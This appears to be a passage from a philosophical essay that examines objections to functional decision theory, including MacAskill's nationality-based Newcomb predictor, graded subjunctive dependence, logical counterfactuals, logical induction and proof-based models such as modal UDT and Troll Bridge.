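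Whether the lesion re-enters the agent's calculation depends on how she describes her function. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version of the problem, suppose she thinks she has a 50% chance of having the lesion. She knows that the non-carrier's function returns "refrain", and she thinks the carrier's function has a 50% chance of returning "smoke". If she learns that *the function she is running* returns "smoke", she must be a carrier, and her expected payoff is $11,000. If she learns that it returns "refrain", her probability of having the lesion falls to one third and her expected payoff is about $663,000, so on this description she refrains.

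If instead she learns that *the carrier's function* returns "smoke", her probability of having the lesion stays at one half, because she has not learned whether that function is hers. Smoking is still better by $500. So a functional decision theorist can use the test without counting the lesion as a predictor if the agent identifies the function by its contents. This requires the same exact indexing that separated the near-twins.

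Even then, the lesion counts as independent of the agent's function only if she already knows how common it is among people who run the carrier's function. Suppose she knows exactly which function she runs but hasn't worked out what it returns, and all she knows about the lesion is that most smokers have it. If she then discovers that her function returns "smoke", she learns that she probably has the lesion, so by the commenter's test the state of her artery would depend on her function.

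One might restrict the test to other algorithms, since an artery isn't one. The blogger's counterexample is an algorithm that checks whether a person has the lesion and, if she does, damages her health and makes her more likely to smoke. Her own output is informative about what this algorithm did, so she would again refrain from smoking. He concludes that FDT needs a measure of how similar two algorithms are that doesn't depend on how well their decisions correlate or on irrelevant resemblances, such as making the same jokes. He doubts that anyone could supply one.

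The commenter denied relying on correlation. In the argument about the two rooms, the agent supposes that FDT returns a certain answer and proves what her twin does. She can't prove this from a fact about her function alone, any more than she could prove that an artery is damaged. She also needs the factual premise that her twin runs the same program in another language. The version of the smoking lesion problem where every link is perfect also includes a factual premise, that everyone who smokes has the lesion. From that premise and the supposition that her function returns "smoke", she can prove that she has the lesion.

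To avoid treating the lesion like a predictor, the functional decision theorist has to allow premises about which program a thing runs and forbid premises about correlations. This restriction is sensible and gives the right answer in both the lesion and predictor problems. But an agent can apply it only if she can already tell which things run her program, which is what the test was supposed to determine.

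## Predictors that do not model the agent, and cases in between

Knowing which things run the agent's program doesn't help when the predictor doesn't run it. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill argues that a predictor can forecast a choice without computing or representing the agent's decision function, and that most ways of predicting people are like this. He thinks FDT will therefore tell an agent to two-box in most versions of Newcomb's problem, which was supposed to motivate the theory.

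### Nationality, past behaviour and a green box

MacAskill gives three examples of how the predictor might make her prediction. She might go by nationality, if Scots tend to one-box and English people tend to two-box. She might know how the agent has acted before. Or she might have painted the transparent box green, knowing that green is the agent's favourite colour and that the agent will struggle to leave the box behind. He also says that the predictor only has to do better than chance to create a Newcomb problem.

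Suppose that 1,000 Scots and 1,000 English people face the boxes, and that the predictor fills box B for every Scot and for nobody else. She is right about 1,200 of the 2,000 people, or 60%, if they choose as follows:

| | One-boxers | Two-boxers |
|---|---|---|
| Scots | 600 people with $1,000,000 each | 400 people with $1,001,000 each |
| English | 400 people with nothing | 600 people with $1,000 each |
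| Average | $600,000 | $401,000 |

One-boxers are richer on average, but only because more of them are Scottish. Their higher average wealth is the usual argument for one-boxing, but within each nation two-boxers have $1,000 more, and one-boxing does not change anyone's nationality.

Commenters on MacAskill's essay pointed out that an EDT agent who knows her nationality and the predictor's method would also two-box, because she learns nothing about box B from her own choice. As with the predictor who goes by eye colour, evidential and causal reasoning lead to different choices in this example only if the agent lacks one of these facts.

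A predictor who uses past behaviour is different, because the agent's earlier choices were outputs of her decision function. Suppose the predictor has no model of the agent, but has watched her face the same two boxes on ten earlier days and forecasts whatever she did most often. If her function had returned "two-box" where it returned "one-box", the tally would have been different, and so would the forecast. An FDT agent can therefore one-box against this predictor, as long as she treats the earlier days as the same problem. Under FDT's exact indexing they are not quite the same, because she now remembers ten days that she didn't remember on the first. If the predictor has only seen how the agent behaves in other matters, such as whether she buys lottery tickets, the agent has much less reason to think that the record depends on what her function returns here.

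The green box case is ambiguous. If the colour makes the agent's hand reach out whatever she decides, her decision function doesn't control her act, and no decision theory can help her. If she values having a green box, that liking is among her goals, which are inputs to her function. The predictor reasons from this one input to a likely output, which is a very crude kind of modelling. But the predictor would make the same forecast about anyone who loved green. If this agent's function returned "one-box" in spite of the colour, the predictor would still have expected her to take both boxes and left box B empty. The agent should therefore take the green box.

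### A narrow criterion and a wide one

FDT's advice about MacAskill's three predictors varies with what counts as subjunctive dependence. On a narrow criterion, a forecast depends on the agent's function only when the predictor runs or represents that function, and an FDT agent two-boxes against all three. MacAskill thinks this undermines the theory, because the case for one-boxing never seemed to him to depend on whether the predictor was simulating the agent or foreseeing her choice in some other way. He says that counting similar algorithms as well wouldn't help, since the predictor may know nothing about the agent except whether she is English or Scottish.

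A functional decision theorist could widen the criterion and say that these forecasts depend on the agent's function even though nobody models it. But MacAskill replies that we can't assess this claim without an account of the dependence. A wide criterion also makes the verdict on smoking harder to defend. Being Scottish is correlated with one-boxing and a full box B, just as having the lesion is correlated with smoking and cancer. If the link between nationality and choice is enough to make the forecast depend on the agent's function, it is hard to see why the link between lesion and choice isn't enough for a similar dependence.

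In their statement of Newcomb's problem, Yudkowsky and Soares say that the predictor has been right 99% of the time, but not how she makes her forecasts. They add afterwards that "we can assume" she builds a model of the agent. The forum post *Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems* defends this assumption by comparing the agent to a calculator. It argues that to predict what a calculator will display, it "seems necessary" to know what function the calculator implements. The nationality predictor shows that modest accuracy doesn't require this. The claim is more plausible for a predictor who is right 99% of the time about people who reason in many different ways, since it is hard to think of a single trait that would sort them so well. But the smoking lesion problem stipulates a trait that does almost exactly this.

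The same post gives a reason for FDT's verdicts that would make the criterion narrower still. The post is mainly about MacAskill's Bomb case, in which an agent has to take one of two open boxes. Right costs $100. Left is free, but it holds a bomb if a long-dead predictor forecast that the agent would take Right. The predictor, who errs once in a trillion trillion cases, made her forecast by simulating the agent. She left a note saying that she forecast Right and put the bomb in Left. MacAskill objects that FDT tells the agent to take Left and burn to death. The post replies that the agent can't know whether she is real or simulated, and that if the simulated agent takes Left, there is no bomb.

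A commenter on the post considered a variant in which the predictor deduces what the agent will do by carefully analysing her brain, without running a simulation. The agent then has no particular reason to think that she might be a simulated copy, yet FDT's advice seems to stay the same. Another commenter answered that FDT doesn't require the agent to consider whether she is in a simulation. This seems right as a reading of Yudkowsky and Soares, who let the predictor's representation be a set of notes on scratch paper. So the possibility of being simulated can't be what makes the forecast predictor-like. A functional decision theorist has to count the analyst as a predictor, and then say how crude an analysis can become before it is no better than knowing someone's nationality.

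### Two kinds of Newcomb problem

Demski gave two replies in his comments on MacAskill's essay, one of which accepts the narrow criterion. He distinguishes evidential Newcomb problems, in which the agent's choice is evidence about the hidden fact, from functional ones, in which the hidden fact depends on her function. Yudkowsky and Soares already accept that a problem can be functional without being evidential. Drescher's transparent version is an example, since the agent can already see what is in box B. Demski thinks one should also expect problems that are evidential but not functional, and that Yudkowsky and Soares would prefer to two-box in them.

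| | Is the choice evidence about the hidden fact? | Does the fact depend on the agent's function? | What an FDT agent does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem with a predictor who models the agent | Yes | Yes | One-boxes |
| Transparent version, with box B visibly full | No | Yes | One-boxes |
| Nationality predictor, when the agent doesn't know her own nationality | Yes | No | Two-boxes |
| Smoking lesion problem | Yes | No | Smokes |

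The reply is convincing about the nationality predictor. Within each nation, two-boxers do better than one-boxers, and an English agent who one-boxes leaves with nothing. The reply also treats this predictor like the lesion, as a theorist who favors smoking in the lesion case should.

MacAskill had seen this suggestion in a draft comment, and answered that FDT would then lose much of its initial motivation. He has a point about one argument that Yudkowsky and Soares often give for FDT, which is that its followers end up with more money. One-boxers also end up with more money on average when the predictor bases its prediction on nationality. The functional decision theorist has to say that a difference in average wealth counts for one-boxing only if box B would have been full had the agent's function returned "one-box". She can't then use the difference in wealth to show that this dependence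 is what matters.

Another commenter said the original intuition was narrower, favouring one-boxing only where it could in some way lead to the predictor putting in the million. He said that CDT, EDT and FDT disagree about what "lead to" means. On this reading, FDT loses nothing by two-boxing against the nationality predictor, because the agent's choice cannot lead to the million.

Yudkowsky and Soares's notion of a fair problem does not fit the nationality predictor well. They call a problem unfair if it directly rewards or punishes agents for their decision procedures, but not if it rewards them for predictions about their actions. The nationality predictor rewards people for a prediction about their actions, yet no English agent could have earned the million by acting differently. To exclude such cases, they would have to add that the prediction must be sensitive to what the agent does,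 and that is the property in dispute.

Demski didn't think the narrow criterion was right as it stood. He agreed that FDT seems to two-box more than one would like, and said that formal toy versions of the theory fail in Agent Simulates Predictor, where the agent has enough computing power to work out the prediction herself. He treated such cases as extra requirements on a future account of what would be different if a function returned a different output. He suggested that one could perhaps solve the easy problem of one-boxing against a strong predictor first, and then look for ways to one-box more generally.

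### Forecasts that contain other people's choices

In his other reply, Demski suggests how the forecast might depend on the agent's function even when the predictor goes by nationality. Suppose the agent is Scottish, and that 10% of Scots read a particular fairy tale as children, which is connected with why she two-boxes. If she one-boxed instead, Demski says, those 10% would quite possibly one-box too. This would somewhat change how Scots behave as a group, which the predictor relies on. He adds that this connection is much weaker, and that a 10% change may not be enough to alter the forecast.

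Whether it is enough depends on how the predictor uses her statistics. Suppose she fills box B for Scots if more than half of them one-box. If 45% do, and the agent's 10% are among the two-boxers, their one-boxing would raise the figure to 55% and fill the box. If only 30% do, the figure would rise to 40%, and the box would stay empty. The agent is like a voter in a bloc. The agent probably won't know the exact figure, but with $1,000 at stake against $1,000,000, she should one-box if she thinks there is more than one chance in a thousand that her bloc is decisive. If the predictor instead fills the box with a probability equal to the share of Scots who one-box, the agent should one-box if her bloc is larger than 0.1% of Scots.

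These figures assume that everyone in the bloc computes the agent's function. The fairy tale might have given its readers the same way of reasoning about boxes, or it might only have made them want to take everything on offer. In the second case, they may use different functions to decide. Supposing that the agent's function returned "one-box" would then not change their choices, and the tale would act like the lesion.

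Demski's suggestion has the advantage, which he doesn't mention, that it excludes the lesion. The nationality predictor relies on a trait, being Scottish, and a rule, that Scots one-box. The agent's function has no influence on her nationality, but the rule summarises what many people chose, and some of them may share her function. The lesion also involves a trait and something like a rule, that carriers get cancer 99% of the time, but that rule is about arteries, not choices. If the carrier's function had returned "refrain", just as many carriers would have had cancer.

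A functional decision theorist can sometimes one-box against a predictor who doesn't model anyone, without giving up the verdict on smoking, but only if the predictor learned its rule from people enough like her. Against a predictor who has always believed, on no evidence, that Scots one-box, she should take both boxes. She also needs to know which people count as enough like her, and under FDT's exact indexing, almost nobody would.

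### How little dependence is enough

Neither MacAskill nor Demski quantifies partial dependence, so this calculation is only an illustration. Let x be the probability that box B is full in the agent's hypothetical for one-boxing, and y the probability in her hypothetical for two-boxing. One-boxing is worth x × $1,000,000, and two-boxing is worth y × $1,000,000 + $1,000. She should one-box whenever x − y is greater than 0.001.

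An EDT agent sets x − y equal to the whole gap in the conditional probabilities. For a predictor who is right 60% of the time, this is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. A CDT agent sets it at zero. Suppose that a functional decision theorist may count any share of the gap as dependence on her function. The share she has to count before it changes her choice is 0.001 divided by the gap:

| Hidden fact | Gap in the conditional probabilities | Share that must count as dependence |
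|---|---|---|
| Forecast by a predictor who is right 51% of the time | 0.02 | 5% |
| Forecast by nationality, right 60% of the time | 0.2 | 0.5% |
| Forecast by a predictor who is right 99% of the time | 0.98 | about 0.1% |
| Cancer in the smoking lesion problem | 0.98 | about 0.1% |

This makes it risky to widen the criterion even a little. A theorist who counts 0.5% of the nationality predictor's gap is indifferent between taking one box and two. If she counted the same 0.5% of the lesion's gap, smoking would raise a carrier's risk of cancer by 0.0049 in her hypotheticals. She would then refrain, because the expected loss of $4,900 exceeds the $1,000 that the pleasure of smoking is worth. Any uniform allowance large enough to stop her preferring two boxes with the nationality predictor is at least 4.9 times what it takes to stop her smoking.

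The figures are so small because the sure gain is only a thousandth of the uncertain one. If the sure gain were $100,000, she would have to count half of the nationality predictor's gap and about 10% of the lesion's. But the standard problems use the smaller sum, so a functional decision theorist can't dismiss slight dependence in them as negligible.

Some kinds of partial dependence have a clear meaning. Suppose a predictor models one agent in ten, chosen at random, with 99% accuracy, and goes by nationality for the rest. An FDT agent who doesn't know whether she was chosen can multiply 0.1 by 0.98 to find that one-boxing raises the probability of a full box by 0.098. She one-boxes, and expects to gain $97,000 by doing so. Her calculation uses how often the forecast goes through the part of the process that contains her function. No part of the process that leads from the lesion to cancer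 contains her function, so the corresponding figure is exactly zero. A functional decision theorist who measures dependence this way therefore has a reason for the zero other than wanting to permit smoking.

An agent may also be unsure how the predictor works, as she is in the original story. If she thinks there is even a 1 in 500 chance that the predictor models her with 99% accuracy, and otherwise treats the forecast as independent of her function, the difference is 0.002 × 0.98 = 0.00196, worth $1,960, so she one-boxes. MacAskill's claim that FDT two-boxes in most Newcomb problems therefore holds only for agents who are almost certain that the predictor isn't modelling them, and few people facing the boxes would be that certain.

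The lesion problem is just as sensitive to doubt. An FDT agent should refrain from smoking if she thinks there is a 1 in 500 chance that the cancer depends on her function as closely as a 99% accurate model's forecast would. A CDT agent would also refrain if she thought there was a 1 in 500 chance that smoking is as harmful as the statistics suggest, but the problem stipulates that smoking doesn't cause cancer. It also stipulates that the lesion causes both, and a functional decision theorist infers from this that the cancer doesn't subjunctively depend on her function. She has to be at least 99.9% sure of that inference, though she has no complete theory of subjunctive dependence.

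### An agent who looks at the cause

MacAskill also objects that FDT treats statistical regularities very differently from predictions, although no sharp line separates them. He imagines a physical process S, such as a lesion, that tends to make people one-box and also causes money to be in box B. An FDT agent two-boxes, because the money is only correlated with her choice. He then supposes that S affects the money through another agent, who looks at S and fills the box if she sees that S will make the person one-box. MacAskill presumes that FDT now recommends one-boxing, because someone is making a prediction. He asks why routing the causal influence through an agent should make such a difference. He also asks about cases in between, where the agent who fills the box understands only part of what she is doing, or none of it.

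One of the commenters, who had edited *Cheating Death in Damascus*, denied that FDT changes its advice here. An FDT agent would one-box only if she thought that S was downstream of her decision. In the simplest graph, S is still upstream, whether or not someone looks at it. This is the right answer if the onlooker merely responds to S. But MacAskill's phrase "sees that S will cause" the person to one-box doesn't settle what she does. She might work in any of these ways:

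- She follows a fixed instruction to fill the box for anyone who has S.
- She consults a list that someone compiled by recording what earlier people with S chose.
- She works out from S how the person will reason, and so what the person's function will return.

To see what an FDT agent should do, we keep S the same and suppose that her function returned something else. Under the fixed instruction, the money stays where it was, so she two-boxes. If the onlooker works out what her function returns, the money changes with the output, so she one-boxes. The onlooker can do this only if S reveals how she decides and not just which way she leans, as with the predictor who reads a whole decision procedure from a genome. The list, like the statistics about Scots, changes only if some of the people on it shared her function.

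The onlooker's understanding doesn't matter in any of these cases. A clerk could follow a written copy of the agent's decision procedure by hand without knowing that it had anything to do with boxes. The result would still depend on the agent's function, just as a calculator's display depends on the sum although the calculator doesn't understand arithmetic. Equally, a brilliant psychologist who obeys the fixed instruction only passes on the effect of S. The advice depends on whether the agent's output is on the route from S to the money, so MacAskill's scale of increasing sophistication doesn't lead from lesion-like things to predictor-like ones.

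### Making the cause more like a predictor

In MacAskill's other series of Newcomb problems, S gradually becomes more complicated and more like an agent, until it resembles a predictor. He says FDT must switch from two-boxing to one-boxing somewhere in the series, and he finds it very implausible that a tiny change in S's physical makeup should affect which choice is rational.

Demski replied that every theory of expected utility has thresholds. If one act is worth 0.999 and another is worth 1, a very small change can reverse the advice. Another commenter gave the example of a traveller choosing between two hotels. If the price of the more expensive one falls in imperceptible steps, at some step she should change her booking. Demski also gave an example for CDT, in which a coin determines the causal structure of the problem. Suppose a biased coin decides whether the predictor fills box B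 before the agent chooses or after seeing the choice, and that it matches the choice 99% of the time either way. The coin's bias doesn't affect the evidence. But if the chance that the predictor fills the box afterward is 0.1%, a CDT agent expects to gain $980 from one-boxing and takes both boxes. If the chance is 0.11%, she expects to gain $1,078 and takes only one.

This shows that a sudden change of advice is not in itself an objection. But in Demski's examples the values of the two options change smoothly and cross. Near the crossing they are almost equal, so it hardly matters which one the agent chooses. The traveller who books the wrong hotel loses a penny. If subjunctive dependence is all or nothing, the values in the series with S jump instead. One step before S counts as an instance of the agent's function, one-boxing is worse by $1,000. One step later, if S matches her choice 99%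 of the time, one-boxing is better by $979,000. Demski's reply doesn't explain this jump, because the criterion itself has jumped, not only the advice that follows from comparing two sums.

The criterion can change abruptly without this being a problem, if something explains the change. Suppose the predictor runs a perfect simulation of the agent, but one faulty instruction at the end makes the program print "two-box" whatever the simulation returns. Correcting that instruction is a tiny physical change, but it makes the forecast depend on the output of the agent's function. An FDT agent should therefore two-box against the faulty program and one-box against the corrected one. Causal relations can change just as abruptly. For example, closing a small gap in a wire can make a switch start to control a light. MacAskill is therefore wrong to suggest that no tiny change in S could matter so much.

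The troublesome changes bring S a little closer to the agent without completing anything. Suppose that S gives the same answers as the agent's function on 89 out of 100 test problems, and that a slight adjustment raises this to 90. If S must match on at least 90 to count as an instance of the function, the adjustment turns one-boxing from a loss of $1,000 into a gain of several hundred thousand, compared with two-boxing. The extra problem doesn't explain this difference, since it needn't have anything to do with boxes. A functional decision theorist who sets the line at 90 can't explain why it isn't at 85.

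She can avoid the jump by making dependence a matter of degree. If S agrees with her on 89 of the 100 problems, she might give a probability of 0.89 to its following her function in the present problem too, and treat its result as unrelated to hers if it doesn't. The difference between her hypotheticals is then 0.89, and the adjustment raises it to 0.90, which makes one-boxing worth $10,000 more. Agreement on other problems is only rough evidence of this probability, since S might match her by luck. The advice still switches at some point, but only where the two options are equally good.

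On this graded view, the switch comes at a probability of 0.001, very near the lesion end of the series, so an FDT agent would one-box against an S that was barely like a predictor. That isn't absurd, given how little she gives up, but it makes the advice depend on fine judgements about crude mechanisms. A plain lump of tissue should get zero. If it has a few parts that respond to the agent's circumstances somewhat as her reasoning would, it might get zero or 0.002, and these values lead to opposite advice. Degrees of dependence remove the unexplained jump, but they require a scale of similarity that nobody knows how to apply at this end of the series.

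### Correlations one can test

One defender of FDT has suggested that agents can do without such a scale. An agent would start with CDT's recommendation, then look for parts of the world whose behaviour translates into her own decisions. She would judge this the way people ordinarily judge whether two processes compute the same function, such as by comparing their code or testing many inputs for disagreement. She would depart from CDT's advice only if she found a probable match that she could benefit from, and would weight the benefit by the probability of the match. No such match connects her to a lesion or to her nationality, so she smokes, and she two-boxes against the predictor that uses her nationality.

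The proposal also allows the advice to switch more than once as predictors improve. The agent one-boxes against a good simulator, but if she can detect whether she is inside the simulation, the best function returns "one-box" there and "two-box" outside, and she leaves with $1,001,000. A predictor that people could outwit this way would not be right about them 99% of the time, so this problem differs from Newcomb's. But the example still shows that the dependence is a relation between the predictor and the agent, and that the predictor's sophistication alone doesn't determine it.

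The same defender thinks that an agent should usually two-box against a shrewd human being who goes by gut feeling. With Newcomb's payoffs, this seems wrong by the proposal's own standard. If there is a 1% chance that the person's hunch follows the agent's reasoning as closely as a 99% accurate model would, one-boxing gains the agent an expected $9,800 and loses her $1,000. To avoid this result, the agent would have to ignore matches below some probability, and that cut-off would bring back a jump in the criterion.

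One suggested test is a randomised trial, which doesn't require knowing the predictor's method. Researchers would take a large number of Scots who would otherwise one-box and persuade half of them, chosen at random, to two-box. A predictor that goes by nationality would still fill the box for all of them, while one that models people would leave it empty for nearly everyone in the persuaded half. Because the trial changes people's dispositions, it tests for the causal line that emerged from the precommitment argument, and it would not reveal a dependence on an alien's function. Researchers would also struggle to detect a dependence as weak as the one that matters here. If about half of the boxes were full, they would need some two million people in each group to bring the standard error of the difference down to 0.0005, which is half of the 0.001 at which an agent should change her mind.

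## Whether the dependence can be worked out or must be stipulated

A researcher can change people's dispositions and see whether a predictor's forecasts change with them, but nobody can change what a mathematical function returns. An FDT agent who meets an unfamiliar predictor therefore needs some other way to find out which facts depend on her function. In the problems so far, whoever posed the problem also specified these dependences. A commenter on *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* wrote that FDT can handle any realistic dependence, and that the only difficulty is translating a problem's English description into a graph of dependences.

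### The missing operator

Before giving the rule they use, Yudkowsky and Soares write down a simpler one, which relies on the operator that they can't define. They call it "true":

FDT*(P, x) = the act a that maximises E[V | true(FDT(P, x) = a)]

An agent who has a definition of the operator could calculate from her ordinary beliefs that the forecast would change with her function's output and the lesion wouldn't. Otherwise she needs the graph G, which must already specify both facts.

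Yudkowsky and Soares call working out such graphs from observation and experiment "perhaps the largest open problem" in the study of FDT, and they aren't sure that it can be done satisfactorily within Pearl's framework. They mention a version of FDT in which the agent conditions on her function's output, as an EDT agent conditions on her act. That version would need conditional probabilities that make sense for false logical sentences, which they had no formal way to define.

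Soares had earlier expressed a deeper doubt. In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015), he and Fallenstein asked which laws of logic a deterministic algorithm would break by returning something other than what it does return, and how breaking them would affect other algorithms. They weren't sure these questions were meaningful.

### What follows from an impossibility

Schwarz explains the problem with reasoning from impossible suppositions as mathematicians do. To prove that there is no largest prime, a mathematician supposes that there is one and derives a contradiction. She accepts "if A were the case, B would be the case" whenever she can derive B from A, even if B is absurd. In standard logic, anything follows from a mathematical falsehood. If an FDT agent reasoned this way about an output her function doesn't return, she could conclude that box B would be empty, that it would hold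 a million, and that it would contain a round square.

MacAskill reaches a similar result by looking for the nearest world in which 6288 + 1048 isn't 7336. He thinks either mathematics as a whole would be radically different there, or every mathematical claim would be true. Since the laws of nature rely on mathematics, he ends up imagining a world without atoms or electrons, in which nothing has any value. An agent who reasoned like this could justify any choice. If her function in fact returned "two-box", two-boxing would look better because it would lead to the ordinary world and one-boxing to a worthless one, and the reverse would hold if it returned "one-box".

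Schwarz also argues that the agent's revised beliefs wouldn't be probabilities at all:

1. Suppose that her function in fact returns "one-box". This is the result of a calculation, so it follows from elementary facts of arithmetic.
2. To evaluate two-boxing, she gives probability 1 to the claim that her function returns "two-box".
3. She presumably stays certain of the elementary facts, since otherwise she might doubt whether 0 = 1.
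4. Those facts entail that her function does not return "two-box". Probabilities can't fall when one moves from a claim to what it entails, so she should give this probability 1 too.
5. She would then be certain of a claim and of its denial, which no probability function allows.

This matters because Yudkowsky and Soares say that James Joyce's representation theorem applies to FDT. Such a theorem shows that anyone whose preferences meet certain conditions acts as if maximising expected utility. Joyce's version assumes that a person's beliefs remain coherent when she supposes an act, and Schwarz doubts that an FDT agent's beliefs would.

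Yudkowsky and Soares can use the graph to partly answer these three objections. They regard a hypothetical as a set of notes, perhaps very sparse, rather than a possible world that exists independently of the agent. Their graph for Newcomb's problem has no variables for the laws of arithmetic or for atoms, so changing the output doesn't affect either, and the probabilities of the graph's six variables stay coherent. But the agent avoids the contradiction only because her model omits the facts that would produce it. She still needs a reason to include the forecast among the things that change and to exclude everything else.

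Schwarz asks whether FDT's answers to other problems stay fixed when its answer to one problem changes, and the graph doesn't explain why they would or wouldn't. In their transparent version of Newcomb's problem, Yudkowsky and Soares use separate variables for the output on seeing a full box and the output on seeing an empty one, with no arrow between them. So they hold one answer fixed while changing the other, although both come from FDT. If the two answers always changed together, the value of one-boxing would fall from $990,010 to $990,000, because the agent would also leave the $1,000 behind in the 1% of cases where the predictor errs and box B is empty. FDT would still recommend one-boxing here, but the choice between the two treatments does change its advice in the case of a twin who has one different belief. Nothing in FDT's formula favours either treatment.

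Schwarz adds that philosophers understand fairly well how to suppose that a particular event had happened, such as a match being struck at noon. A supposition about what FDT returns concerns every time and place, and he knows of no good model for suppositions that general, even when what is supposed is possible.

### Suppositions that nobody has refuted

Yudkowsky and Soares consider the difficulty technical rather than philosophical. Mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if the twin prime conjecture were false, although either the conjecture or its negation is probably a contradiction. An FDT agent also only has to answer questions such as how a certain predictor's forecast would differ if her function returned a different output, which requires much less than a general theory of impossible suppositions. People do this fairly well, since they often notice that someone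 is predicting them and consider how their choices affect the prediction.

People do have this skill, but it is weak evidence that they are supposing something impossible. A person who thinks "if I were someone who broke promises, she wouldn't have trusted me" is supposing that she had a different character, and she could have had one. Schwarz's suggestion that an agent should suppose she is the kind of agent who makes a certain choice would explain the skill equally well, but it wouldn't support cooperating with the alien.

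The comparison with mathematicians also depends on nobody knowing whether the conjecture is true. The forum post *sketch validity criterion for logical counterfactuals* turns this into a rule that a supposition about logic is valid only while the agent doesn't know it is false. This stops her from deriving whatever she likes from a known falsehood.

Once an FDT agent has worked out that her function returns "one-box", she knows that "two-box" is false, and the rule forbids her to evaluate two-boxing again. She couldn't check her choice or explain, as Yudkowsky and Soares want her to, that box B would probably have been empty if she had taken both. The rule also doesn't settle what else changes under a supposition it allows. An agent who hasn't yet worked out what she will do may suppose that her function returns "smoke", but she still needs to know whether to imagine a lesion as well.

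Logical induction, which Soares helped to devise, gives a more developed account of reasoning before one knows the answer. It assigns probabilities to mathematical claims and revises them as proofs come in. The probabilities work like prices, between 0 and 1, in a market where the claims are traded. Roughly, the prices must be good enough that no trader with limited computing power can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. A person using this method can give a 50% probability to a contradictory claim, as long as she hasn't found the contradiction.

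MacAskill had cited an argument that FDT's probabilities can't exist, because any probability function requires certainty about logical facts and everything they entail. Demski replied that logical induction answers much of this objection, since its probabilities have many of the virtues of ordinary ones without requiring that certainty. But he said it had so far yielded only a way of conditioning on uncertain logical claims, which is closer in spirit to EDT and agrees with FDT in some problems but not in general.

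Conditioning isn't enough to work out the dependence, because an agent who knows little about the lesion can take "my function returns 'smoke'" as a sign that she has it, and refrain from smoking. Logical induction lets her be uncertain about what her function returns, but it doesn't distinguish a lesion from a predictor.

Conditioning also becomes unreliable as she grows sure of what she will do, because she has almost no evidence about the acts she never performs. One remedy is to explore by picking an act at random on a small fraction of occasions. According to *Embedded Agency* (2019), an agent who doesn't learn from exploration has no guarantee of learning realistic suppositions, but an agent who does still seems to get some cases wrong.

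Random exploration can lead an agent to two-box in Newcomb's problem. Suppose she faces the boxes every day and nearly always takes one, but on one day in a hundred she lets a coin toss that the predictor can't foresee decide. The predictor goes by her usual habit and fills box B almost every day. When the coin makes her take both boxes, she usually gets $1,001,000, so she learns that two-boxing pays better and switches. Box B is then usually empty, and on the days when the coin makes her take one box she usually gets nothing, so she keeps two-boxing, as a CDT agent would. The same method works in the smoking lesion problem, because people who smoke on the toss of a coin have the lesion no more often than anyone else. An FDT agent needs a method that treats the two cases differently, but conditioning can make both the prediction and the lesion vary with her choice, while random exploration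 holds both fixed.

### Models that use proofs instead of arrows

Demski's best evidence that FDT's suppositions make sense comes from toy models of small, exactly specified worlds. The one he considers most interesting is modal UDT, a version of updateless decision theory that uses the logic of provability. The agent is deterministic and performs only one act, but she still has a definite range of possibilities to consider because she can't prove in advance which act it will be.

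In a simple version, the agent is a program with access to its own code and its world's code. It goes through the possible payoffs from best to worst. For each one, it looks for a proof that if it performs a certain act, it gets that payoff. It performs the first act for which it finds such a proof.

Suppose that the predictor forecasts her by running her program, and never errs. The world's code then guarantees that one-boxing pays $1,000,000 and two-boxing pays $1,000. The agent reasons as follows:

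1. She looks for an act that would pay $1,001,000. No act does, so she could prove "if I two-box, I get $1,001,000" only by proving that she doesn't two-box, since anything follows from a false statement. But if she found that proof, she would two-box. Her logic would then have proved something false. If her logic is sound, there is no such proof, and the same goes for one-boxing.
2. She looks for an act that would pay $1,000,000. She can prove that one-boxing does, because the forecast comes from her own program. She one-boxes.

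The order of the search prevents the nonsense that Schwarz describes. Impossible suppositions imply everything, but the agent can't find out which suppositions are impossible early enough to be misled.

One can add a lesion to the same kind of world by writing it into the code as a fixed fact. Suppose that anyone with the lesion dies and nobody else does. If the agent has it, smoking pays $1,000 and refraining pays nothing. If she doesn't, smoking pays $1,001,000 and refraining pays $1,000,000. Either way, she finds a proof that smoking gives her the higher sum before she finds one for refraining, so she smokes. The model therefore yields both of FDT's verdicts without anyone having to stipulate the dependence. The forecast varies with her act because the world's code runs her program to produce it, while the code sets the lesion without running her program.

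This improves on a stipulated graph, since the modeller specifies only how the world works and the agent derives what depends on her. However, she needs to know the complete code of her world. The model also has a perfect predictor and no probabilities, so it doesn't cover the predictor who is 99% accurate or the one who predicts from nationality.

The lesion in this world also doesn't make anyone smoke. To restore the correlation, the lesion would have to alter the agent's program, and then the agent with the lesion would be a different agent. A commenter on MacAskill's essay thinks this difficulty is general. He says that one can't sensibly ask what a mathematically specified theory, such as a proof-based version of updateless decision theory, would do "if it had the smoking lesion", because an agent disposed to smoke is following some other theory. In his view, the question becomes nonsense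 when made precise, though it sounds reasonable.

His claim is too strong for a lesion that, like Yudkowsky and Soares's, changes only what a person wants, because two agents can follow the same theory with different goals. But Yudkowsky and Soares also need the agent not to know her own goals. According to the forum post *Timeless Decision Theory and Meta-Circular Decision Theory*, FDT's predecessor has the tickle defence built in, because an agent conditions on the starting state of her own computation, including her goals. An agent who can't observe her goals is "taking a step outside" the theory as formulated. FDT's graph for the lesion problem therefore extends the earlier theory, and the simple proof-based model has nothing that corresponds to it.

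Demski's other model is a one-player game, drawn as a tree of the moves that chance or the player might make. When the player can't tell two points in the tree apart, she has to follow the same strategy at both. To represent a predictor who simulates the player, one can give her a move inside the simulation and another in front of the real boxes, and stipulate that she can't tell them apart. Any strategy that one-boxes in the simulation then also one-boxes in front of the real boxes, so the best strategy is to one-box.

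In a game version of the smoking lesion, chance would first decide whether the player has the lesion. If she can't tell, she has to follow the same strategy whether she has it or not, so her smoking can't be a sign of the lesion. If she can tell, carriers may smoke more than non-carriers, but she learns nothing about the lesion from her own choice. As in the proof-based model, the player smokes, but the game can't represent the original problem, in which she doesn't know whether she has the lesion and her choice is evidence of it. The modeller also has to decide which points in the game the player can't tell apart, and so stipulates which predictors contain her.

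Basing suppositions on proofs can also mislead an agent, as the Troll Bridge problem shows. A troll will blow up a bridge if the agent crosses it and her logic is inconsistent. She wants to cross if the bridge is safe. She reasons that if she could prove that crossing leads to an explosion, she would cross only if her logic were inconsistent, and the troll would then blow up the bridge. She has now shown that if the claim "crossing leads to an explosion" is provable, it is true. Löb's theorem states that a system which can show this about a claim can also prove the claim. She therefore proves that crossing leads to an explosion, and does not cross.

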